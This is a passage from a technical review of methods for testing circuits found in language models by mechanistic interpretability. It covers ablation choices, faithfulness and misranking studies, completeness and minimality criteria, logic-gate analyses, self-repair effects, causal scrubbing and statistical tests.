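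Miller and colleagues then retested the hand-found IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, kept each head of the circuit only at the token positions where it has a role, and recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference. The scores rose substantially when Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of heads. The median was well over 100 per cent when they replaced edges at specific positions, the test that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Ignoring token positions consistently lowered the scores. Inserting values from single prompts instead of averages also lowered them, although this difference was not statistically significant for edges.

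Even small details affected the score. The circuit scored higher on prompts in which the repeated name comes first. It also scored higher the more prompts went into the average. An average over one prompt is just a value from that prompt, so an average over few prompts should behave somewhat like resample ablation, which gave lower scores. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages, as in the example above, raised the score substantially.

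Results for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Miller and colleagues point out that if Wang and colleagues' test had returned more than 100 per cent or less than zero, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have included different edges.

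Miller and colleagues found similar problems with the Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation in a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Its discoverers had described the circuit as edges at specific token positions, but had tested whole heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the edges, the circuit did much better with the missing edges set to average values than to values from other prompts. It scored low when its edges were restricted to the specified token positions, which suggests that the model does a significant part of the computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

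### What each replacement leaves in place

Suppose an edge carries the signal $s + d$ on the clean prompt and $s + d'$ on the corrupted one, where $s$ is the part common to both. Resample ablation replaces $d$ with $d'$ but keeps $s$. Mean ablation also keeps $s$, while zero ablation removes both $s$ and $d$.

In IOI, the shared part includes the information that the sentence is about people and that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if the goal is only to understand how the model picks the right name.

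The inserted part $d'$ can itself make the model's answers worse. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every component with its average, the model got about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing. When they used values from a corrupted prompt instead, it got none right, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit got none right either. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact. A corrupted prompt with no right answer, like the IOI prompts with three unrelated names, avoids this problem.

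Zero ablation has a different side effect, because it also removes signals that are the same on every prompt. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, s_1 + s_2 - 10)$. The signal $s_1$ arrives on an edge in the circuit and is 4 if the prompt repeats a name and 0 otherwise. The signal $s_2$ comes from outside the circuit and is 8 on every prompt. In the full model, the neuron outputs 2 when a name is repeated and 0 when it isn't. Resample and mean ablation both leave $s_2$ at 8, so the neuron's output doesn't change. Zero ablation sets $s_2$ to 0, so the neuron's total input is at most −6, compared with −2 or 2 in the full model, and it outputs 0 on every prompt. The circuit then fails the test even though it contains every edge that carries information about the names.

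Whether the edge that supplies the constant 8 belongs in the circuit depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues found a similar case in a model whose workings are fully known because it was built with Tracr, which compiles simple algorithms into the weights of a small transformer. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to one attention head carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit if edges are tested by zeroing, which destroys this information, but not if they are tested by resampling, which leaves it unchanged.

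Conmy and colleagues compared three search methods, including ACDC, all of which used resampling. They counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, although resampling does not require it, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted all three methods to work on edges and compared the results with the circuit that resampling does require. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

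### Choosing the replacement by optimisation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that it never encountered in training. Only deletion shows how much the missing component matters, so they look for the replacement that causes as little spoofing as possible. For a component $A$ it is the constant

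$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output $M(x)$. Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

Suppose a component outputs 5 on nine prompts out of ten and 15 on the tenth, and the loss is the distance between the inserted value and the real one. The average losses are:

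| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0 |
| The mean, 6 | 1.8 |
| The value from a random prompt | 1.8 |
| The optimal constant, 5 | 1.0 |

The loss of 1.0 is unavoidable for any replacement that contains no information about the current prompt, and any loss above that is spoofing. Li and Janson prove that, in general, no replacement independent of the prompt has a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the inserted value is random but independent of the prompt, its expected loss is an average of the losses that each possible value would cause as a constant, and that average can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

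The choice of ablation method makes a large difference in practice. For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as replacement with zeros, 33 per cent as much as replacement with averages, 18 per cent as much as using random IOI prompts, and 89 per cent as much as using prompts that match the original except for the names. For whole circuits of 1,000 edges, the best that Li and Janson found with optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32 per cent lower than the best with matched prompts, 62 per cent lower than with averages and 88 per cent lower than with random IOI prompts.

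Li and Janson also used the hand-found IOI circuit to compare the methods. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss than the hand-found one. With the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found one had 84 to 85 per cent less loss. They take this as a sign that the other tests exaggerate the faults of a good circuit. Their argument depends on the hand-found circuit being close to the right one, which a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

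Optimal ablation may also overstate how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour. Li and Janson fit one constant for each node whose outgoing edges they ablate. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that write to the residual stream, and each constant consists of 768 numbers, so the method can adjust up to roughly 120,000 numbers. Li and Janson concede that this may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, though they doubt that a model would have many of these for a complex task.

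The constants contain no information about the current prompt, but they can contain information about the task. If nine prompts in ten had the same answer, a constant could supply it, and a circuit with no edges could be right 90 per cent of the time. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well a circuit can do with the help of the best possible constants, rather than on its own.

### Requiring a circuit to work with everything else at zero

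The strictest test runs the circuit with no contribution from the other 97 per cent of the network. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

Yu and colleagues made an early case for requiring a circuit to reproduce the behaviour alone. They tested ACDC's IOI circuit, which has 2.45 per cent of the edges, by setting all the other edges to zero. It got 51.6 per cent of the prompts right, about the same as guessing between two names. DiscoGP's circuit, with 2.03 per cent of the edges, got every prompt right, so the requirement can be met. DiscoGP's circuits contain more heads in the early layers than ACDC's and fewer in the middle and late layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that tests with corrupted values had overlooked essential parts of the computation.

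They also measured how much corruption changes the signals, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The signals on an edge had an average similarity of 0.996 between a clean IOI prompt and its corrupted partner, compared with 0.597 between a clean prompt and an unrelated sentence. They argue that supposedly disabled edges may therefore still carry a lot of information about the task.

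They are right about information that the two prompts share, but the similarity doesn't show that the answer leaks through. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.996 still differ by about 9 per cent of their length, and that difference could contain everything that distinguishes one name from another. The values also come from a run on the corrupted prompt, so they can't contain anything unique to the clean one.

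The opposing argument is that zero is an arbitrary value. For a component whose output is always between 7 and 9, zero is an extreme signal. A circuit that fails under zeros may therefore lack part of the mechanism, or it may lack only a constant, like the 8 in the neuron example. ACDC's 51.6 per cent could come from either, because ACDC searched with corrupted values, which doesn't select for edges that supply constants.

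Success with the rest of the network set to zero is also ambiguous, because the remaining parts run in conditions that never occur in normal use. A search that trains masks under those conditions may put together a computation that the model doesn't normally perform. Pruning found a circuit for choosing between "is" and "when" in a model that had never learned the task, which suggests that this can happen.

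Passing at zero therefore shows that the selected edges can do the task by themselves, but not that the model does the task this way.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and the replacement could matter here even if the absolute scores don't. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a faithfulness score can identify the better of two circuits. The two circuits in each pair are the same size, so having fewer edges can't explain why one performs worse.

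They gave every circuit two scores. The first, $F$, is faithfulness as a researcher would normally measure it: the KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The missing signals come from other prompts, averages or zeros. The second score, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same top answer as the full model on 100 different prompts. For $Q$, the missing signals always come from other prompts. A pair of circuits $B$ and $W$ is misranked if

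$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

In words, $B$ agrees with the model more often, but the faithfulness score prefers $W$.

The main tests used four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Docstring, predicting the letters of an acronym, and Greater-Than, which involves completing a range of years with a later year. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is how often the circuit picks a later year. Geng and colleagues also used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark with known mechanisms.

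Their first experiment used no search method. They took each published circuit and replaced some of its components, from a single one up to 75 per cent, with components from outside the circuit. When they filled in the missing signals with signals from other prompts, KL divergence misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of the pairs of edited circuits on the four main tasks. On Greater-Than, using zeros instead raised the rate from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score picked a later year less often than the other circuit, by an average of 26 percentage points.

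Replacing activations with zeros wasn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, replacing activations with averages misranked 33.9 per cent of the pairs, while using zeros misranked only 3.9 per cent.

Their second experiment used the output of four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They ran each method 30 times per task with different prompts and compared the resulting circuits with one another. On the four main tasks, the share of misranked pairs was:

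| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and the replacements change those signals. One circuit may perform better than another with the changed signals without being closer to what the model normally does. If the replacements are zeros, a circuit that relies on the neuron in the earlier example would look useless, while a worse circuit that does not need the constant would look better.

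To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference in $Q$ of at least half a percentage point. They restored the full model's signals on some of the edges outside the circuits and recalculated the KL divergence. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, starting with about 80 per cent of the receiving nodes and going down to about 5 per cent. An attempt counted as successful only if the better circuit now had the lower divergence, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring signals at the 5 per cent level was enough, which typically meant the inputs of a single node.

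### How much the misranking results prove

$Q$ is itself the result of an ablation test, which uses signals from other prompts and scores only the top answer. Calling circuits "misranked" assumes that this test identifies the better one. The 53.4 per cent for Greater-Than therefore means that KL divergence under zero ablation and agreement under resampling rank the circuits in almost unrelated orders. Someone who considers zero ablation the proper test could take the same figure as evidence against resampling.

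Geng and colleagues have reason to trust $Q$ because it falls as they swap out more of a published circuit. On IOI, it drops from 99 per cent for the original circuit to about 48 per cent when they have swapped out three-quarters of the edges. The InterpBench models provide stronger evidence, because the researchers know which parts produce the behaviour. In 129 of 180 comparisons on one of these models, KL divergence under zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the true mechanism. Those edited circuits agreed with the model less often than the true mechanism did, by an average of 61 percentage points.

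Zero ablation is therefore a poor way to choose between circuits that need normal activations in the rest of the model. The study didn't include DiscoGP, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for circuits that a search has built to work without those activations.

With values from other prompts, $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of replacement, so this objection doesn't apply. But most of the errors are tiny. Half of the misranked pairs from the four search methods differed by 0.67 percentage points or less, and only 36 of 959 differed by at least five. Each circuit answered 100 test prompts with each of three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A different sample of prompts could reverse many of these pairs. Some disagreement is also inevitable because the two scores measure different things, as circuits B and C in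 the first table show. When zeros are the replacement values, the differences are larger, with 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs differing by at least five points.

One circuit can be better than another and still fail on most prompts. By the standard of $Q$, the published Docstring circuit gives the model's answer only 34 per cent of the time, which fits the low confidence that Miller and colleagues had in it under resampling. Edge-SP's circuits average 37 per cent. Correctly choosing the better of the two therefore does little to explain the mechanism.

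Changing the score doesn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues repeated the analysis with logit difference, treating higher values as better even when they exceeded the model's own. For edited IOI circuits under zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 20 per cent of the pairs and logit difference misranked 79 per cent, so choosing the circuit with the lower logit difference would have been right more often. For Greater-Than, KL divergence did worse, misranking 53 per cent compared with 25 per cent for logit difference.

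The 96 reversals out of 100 are also weaker evidence than they seem. Restoring real signals brings both circuits closer to the full model, and it may supply information that neither could compute. Even if each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 92 per cent of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, and each success also had to hold on new prompts, so 92 per cent isn't an estimate of what chance would produce here. But Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, such as restoring signals in the same way for pairs that the score had ranked correctly and counting how often the ranking became wrong. Without such a control, the experiment shows that the preference depends on the background signals, but not that restoring them specifically favours the better circuit.

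### What speaks for each choice

Values from a matched corrupted prompt are suited to studying how a model tells two inputs apart. They keep most of each signal normal, and for single components their effects are close to those of optimal ablation. But someone has to construct the prompt pairs. Li and Janson point out that this takes judgement for every new task and may be impossible for some, especially for general behaviours that don't depend on one or two decisive words.

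Average activations require only a reference set of prompts, not pairs of prompts, and they are less likely than activations from a single prompt to push the model towards a specific wrong answer. The IOI circuit's score rose with the number of prompts in the average, so researchers should report the size and content of the reference set with their results.

Optimal ablation is the best way to find out how much a given set of edges could do, because it minimizes spoofing. But it takes more compute, because the best constants depend on which edges are missing, so a researcher must refit them for every circuit. This makes it impractical for ACDC, which tests thousands of circuits in sequence, but it works with mask learning, which can train the constants and masks together.

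Setting activations outside the circuit to zero is the right way to test the claim that a few per cent of the network can do a task without the rest. A pass directly supports that claim, whereas a pass with any other replacement leaves open how much the rest of the network contributed. A failure with zeros is only weak evidence against a circuit found by resampling.

Logit difference suits tasks with one obvious wrong alternative, and it shows whether the circuit's preference for the right answer is too weak or exaggerated. KL divergence is better for checking whether the circuit imitates the model, including its uncertainty, and accuracy is better for checking whether the circuit would produce the right answer. Reporting all three takes little extra work because they come from the same runs. Miller and colleagues add that the test should use the same units as the claim, so a circuit made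 of edges needs an edge-level test, and one with specific token positions needs a test that enforces those positions.

Even when several scores agree on which of two circuits is better, they can be wrong. Geng and colleagues found that in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between the search methods' circuits on the four main tasks, KL divergence, logit difference and a score based on probabilities all gave a better score to the circuit that agreed with the model less often.

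## Testing whether anything is missing or unnecessary

A faithful circuit can still leave out a second way of doing the task, or include edges that the task doesn't need. Researchers test for both problems by removing pieces of the circuit and observing the effect.

### Completeness and minimality in practice

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing any set $K$ of its nodes has a similar effect on the circuit and the full model, and minimal if removing each node has a large effect once some set $K$ of other nodes is gone. Their IOI circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. They chose $K$ in three ways: ten random subsets, whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and a greedy search. The greedy search starts with nothing removed, then repeatedly draws a few heads at random and removes the one with the largest effect.

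The circuit passed the tests with random subsets and whole classes, but the greedy search found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. One of these subsets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Such subsets show that the circuit is incomplete, but not what it lacks, because they mix heads with different functions.

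Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full 26-head circuit's score was off by 0.46. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness and size would choose the naive circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the removals reduced its performance much more than the model's. The greedy search, which was the hardest test, didn't show that the full circuit was better, because both circuits did about equally badly.

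For minimality, Wang and colleagues looked for a suitable $K$ for each head. Four of the results were:

| Head | Heads removed first | Logit difference before removing the head | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token head 0.1 | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition head 7.9 | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Name mover 9.6 | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
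| Backup name mover 9.0 | The name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

All 26 heads passed, but each had to change the model's logit difference by only 1 per cent. Head 9.0 changed it by 0.04, or 1.1 per cent. Removing head 9.6 improved the score, but the head still passed because the criterion ignores the direction of the change. Shi and colleagues provide statistical tests for deciding whether a part is unnecessary.

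### Circuits that pass when they shouldn't

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, constructed small networks in which these criteria give strange answers. In one, node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the network adds up all three outputs. The two constants cancel, but if only one of them is present, the answer is wrong. With zero ablation, the results are:

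| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two nodes in the three-node circuit are useless because they only add constants that cancel each other. The circuit still counts as minimal because the test removes one node at a time, and removing either constant leaves the other uncancelled. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test should try removing groups of nodes. This is more reliable, but there are again too many subsets to test.

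The circuit with A and +1 is incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete. This is because the definition of completeness includes the case where $K$ is empty, which is the faithfulness test. Anything that makes a circuit unfaithful, including a harmful extra node, therefore makes it incomplete. The definition also doesn't involve adding nodes to the circuit, so it can't be used to identify which one is missing.

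Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the graph divides the network. If one node outputs the sum of −1 and +1, removing it changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal. The result also depends on the ablation method, because replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros would leave both constants unchanged, and the test would correctly count them as unnecessary.

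### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain missing edges by how a node combines its inputs. They distinguish three kinds of combination, which they call gates. Suppose two edges, $a$ and $b$, lead to one node. A 1 means that the edge carries its clean signal, and a 0 that it carries the corrupted one:

| $a$ | $b$ | AND | OR | ADDER |
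|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and denoising starts in the bottom row. Changing one edge therefore doesn't change the output of an OR gate under noising or of an AND gate under denoising, but it changes the output of an ADDER under both.

Most circuit searches use noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues built a small transformer to test these searches. In it, ACDC and Edge Pruning found only one of the two edges of an OR gate, and EAP found neither.

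The gates also affect how small a circuit can be. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. If a behaviour depended on ten OR gates with three edges each, a faithful circuit could have ten edges, while the model would use 30. The smallest circuit whose removal disables the behaviour contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate.

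### A circuit with three edges

Gates can also feed into one another. Suppose the output is 1 if edge $a$ is clean and at least one of $b$ and $c$ is clean too, or in symbols, $a \wedge (b \vee c)$:

| $a, b, c$ | 1,1,1 | 0,1,1 | 1,0,1 | 1,1,0 | 1,0,0 | 0,1,0 | 0,0,1 | 0,0,0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ACDC-style search that tests the edges in alphabetical order goes as follows:

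1. Corrupt $a$. The output falls to 0, so the search keeps $a$.
2. Corrupt $b$. The output stays at 1 because $c$ is intact, so the search drops $b$.
3. Corrupt $c$. With $b$ already corrupted, the output falls to 0, so the search keeps $c$.

The resulting circuit, $a$ and $c$, is faithful and has no unnecessary edges. It is also necessary, since ablating both edges in the full model destroys the behaviour. But it is incomplete because it lacks $b$, and only comparing the circuit with the model after a partial removal reveals this. If we remove $K = \{c\}$ from both, the circuit outputs 0, but the model still outputs 1 by using $b$.

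Denoising a single edge doesn't help here, since restoring $a$, $b$ or $c$ alone leaves the output at 0. A sequential denoising search can do better. It starts with all three edges corrupted, restores them one at a time, and leaves an edge clean if restoring it had no effect. If it tests the edges in alphabetical order, it leaves $a$ clean. Restoring either $b$ or $c$ then changes the output, so the search returns $b$ and $c$. Together, the two searches find all three edges. But if the denoising search tests $a$ last, it returns only $a$.

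### What combining noising and denoising changes

Chen, Yang and colleagues modified ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to use both noising and denoising. Their version of ACDC, for example, adds together the changes from noising and denoising an edge, and drops the edge if the sum is below the threshold. This recovers a simple OR gate in full. In the example with three edges, it would still drop either $b$ or $c$, because $a$ stays corrupted in the denoising run and hides their effects. The method's theory assumes that each gate leads directly to the output.

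The experiments compared the ordinary and combined versions of ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP on GPT-2 small, at six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges and on three tasks: IOI, completing a year and grammatical agreement. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size, especially for EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones with ACDC and Edge Pruning, but much more faithful with EAP, as one would expect if plain EAP had missed whole OR gates.

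The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Over 30 runs on IOI with 1,000-edge circuits, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed was lower by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. These improvements are modest, since two circuits of this size can differ on up to 2,000 edges.

To estimate how common each gate is, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran the noising and denoising searches separately. They classified edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER. The shares depended on the search method:

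| Method | Shares of edges |
|---|---|
| ACDC | AND, OR and ADDER nearly equal |
| EAP | Few OR edges |
| Edge Pruning | Few AND or OR edges, mostly ADDER |

These shares don't show how the network itself is built. They differ between methods, and the classification mislabels edges when a search keeps one edge of a gate that it can't fully detect. For an OR gate with two edges, ACDC keeps one under noising and both under denoising. The edge found twice then counts as ADDER, although it belongs to an OR gate. The same happens to one edge of a two-edge AND gate. The shares also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If one is much larger, many of its additional edges are really ADDER edges that the smaller circuit left out. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore used circuits of about equal size.

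The classification does fit what is known about IOI in one respect. In ACDC's circuits, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates combined heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head through an OR gate, so any of them could supply the signal.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An OR gate has several inputs active at once, but a network can also contain parts that become active only when another part fails. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the right name to the output, and the two negative name movers had become less negative. One of them, head 10.7, even began to support the right answer. Judged by this experiment alone, the name movers would seem almost unnecessary to the model.

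Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could train it to keep working when parts fail. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

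They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that logit once all later layers have responded. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect ablation to also disrupt later layers that use the signal. In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the reduction, so ablating an attention layer that contributed 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

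This compensation has at least three causes, and only one of them involves a backup:

- Another attention layer takes over the job. McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after this, because cutting off one set of heads makes others grow in importance.
- A later part that was suppressing the signal suppresses it less. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.
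- Layer normalisation amplifies what remains, because ablating a head usually shortens the vector that it rescales.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, and roughly estimated that normalisation alone made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia models appeared to be repaired, although no later head or MLP block could compensate for them. For one such head, on the tokens where it mattered most, normalisation amplified the remaining signal in 91 per cent of cases when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99 per cent when it was replaced with an average, and all cases when it was replaced with zeros. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model has a second mechanism for the task.

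Rushing and Nanda also found that the amount of repair varies greatly between heads and between tokens. This can mislead a search with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, the search drops a head with a direct effect of 0.5 when later parts restore 70 per cent of it, because the logit then changes by only 0.15. The search keeps a head with a direct effect of 0.25 and no repair. They expect such errors mainly among borderline components, because a few components are far more important than the rest and usually stay above the threshold even after partial repair. They suggest freezing the normalisation during ablation, avoiding zero ablation, and patching individual paths instead of whole components.

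The problem may be greater in newer models than in GPT-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers routinely reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. This happened in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction. In models with this behavior, ablating a layer should therefore also reduce the correction that follows it, which makes the layer look less important than it is. Most evidence about IOI comes from GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show how large this error is in those models.

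Whether a circuit should include backup components depends on what one wants to know. Niels and Iván describe a network in which node B1 does part of a task and inhibits B2, which takes over if B1 fails. By Wang and colleagues' definition, a complete circuit must include B2, although B2 does nothing in a normal run. This is appropriate for finding what would have to be removed to stop the behaviour, but less so for explaining how the model normally produces it.

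Chen and colleagues found several circuits for one task. They argue that backups can't explain this, because all of those circuits are already active in the normal model. But their tests don't show that the circuits are active there. Running one circuit with everything else set to zero also switches off whatever might have been inhibiting it, so a backup could pass the test too. Ruling this out would require measuring what each circuit contributes when the whole model is running.

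### Causal scrubbing

All the tests so far show only which parts matter, so a circuit can pass them even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test claims about what the parts do. It is based on the idea that an explanation of a network implies which internal signals one can swap without changing the network's behaviour. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the method as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

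The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. State which parts matter and what each of them computes from the prompt.
2. For each part that matters, find another prompt on which the claimed result is the same, and use the signal from that prompt.
3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, use the signal from a random prompt.
4. Compare the model's performance with its normal performance.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads transmit only the position of the first "John". Their signals should then be interchangeable between any two prompts in which the repeated name is in the same place. The patching experiment in which Wang and colleagues changed only the names amounts to a partial test of this. It lowered the logit difference, so the hypothesis is incomplete. They found that a simple formula fits their various swaps well:

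$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the information about position is right and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is defined the same way for the name's identity, except that it is 0 if the name is unrelated. The heads transmit both kinds of information, and position has more than twice the effect. A test that only keeps or removes these heads couldn't have separated the two effects.

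Causal scrubbing takes more work than an ordinary ablation. Someone has to explain every part of the circuit, because programs like ACDC don't produce explanations. The test also needs many more prompts, since it works backwards from the output and draws new ones for each part's inputs, then for the inputs of those inputs. If every part reads from three others, it needs 27 separate prompts three steps back.

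A wrong hypothesis can still pass if the swaps help the model on some prompts and hurt it on others, so its average loss stays the same. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggests averaging the absolute differences on individual prompts instead. The discussion also notes that hypotheses can pass because they are not specific enough. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that treats the entire network as a single part that computes the model's answer is true and passes, but doesn't explain how the network computes it.

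### Accuracy of the complement

Because testing every subset is impractical, many researchers ablate only the entire circuit and measure how well its complement does the task. If the complement still gets most answers right, the model has another way to do the task and the circuit is incomplete. If the complement fails, the circuit is necessary under that ablation but may still be incomplete, like the circuit of $a$ and $c$ above.

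The complement's failure is even less informative if the search was designed to produce it. DiscoGP's completeness term favors circuits that include edges whose removal disables the rest of the network, and one edge from each AND gate is enough to do that. The failure may also extend well beyond the task, for example if the complement can no longer produce sensible text at all.

Guessing between the two names in IOI gives 50 per cent. The complements of two circuits that Chen and colleagues found with DiscoGP scored 46.2 and 45.8 per cent. The complement of a much smaller circuit, with three edges, scored 31.3 per cent. This lower score does not show that the model's ability was removed more thoroughly.

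With 400 prompts and each name equally likely to be right, guessing would score between 45 and 55 per cent about 95 times in 100. A score of 46 per cent is compatible with guessing, but 31 per cent is far too low for it. Reversing the answers of a complement that scores 31 per cent would make 69 per cent of them right, so something in the remaining network still responds to the difference between the names. It might, for instance, favour the name that occurs twice. A complement that always did so would score zero, although it would have to recognise the repeated name, which is most of what IOI requires.

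The complement would also score 31 per cent if it always ranked the first-mentioned name higher and the right answer came second in 69 per cent of the prompts. Balancing the order of the names, or reporting each order separately, would show whether this less interesting explanation is correct.

A score at chance doesn't prove that the information is gone. Suppose the complement favours the first name by 5.5 logits when that name is right and by 4.5 when it is wrong. It always chooses the first name, so it gets half of the balanced prompts right, but the size of the gap still depends on which name is right. The average logit difference in favour of the right name is worth reporting alongside accuracy, because here it would be 0.5, whereas it would be 0 if the gap were the same in both cases.

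Removing parts of the circuit separately can reveal more than removing all of it. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher, so testing only single edges would have classified each as unnecessary. But when they removed any two, accuracy fell to between 31.3 and 31.6 per cent, almost the same as without all three.

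## Comparing a circuit with chance and with known mechanisms

A circuit that recovers 85 per cent of a model's score is impressive only if other sets of edges of the same size recover much less. Even random circuits can recover some of the score. The best of ten that Wu and Barez tested on astronomy questions had a faithfulness of about 0.2, and random circuits could do better when the replacement signals preserve most of the information. Researchers therefore compare a circuit with random alternatives from the same network, or rerun the search on a network that never learned the task. Some have also built networks with known mechanisms, so that they can check whether a search finds them.

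### Five statistical tests

Shi and colleagues devised five tests for circuits. Each test assumes a null hypothesis, which they rejected if data at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time under that assumption.

Three of the tests, which they call idealised, concern properties that a perfect circuit would have. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

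$$H_0:\ \left|\,P\big(s(C(x), y) > s(M(x), y)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1.$$

The test ignores how far the circuit's logit difference is from the model's. A circuit fails if its logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt, but passes if it is 5 above on half of the prompts and 5 below on the other half.

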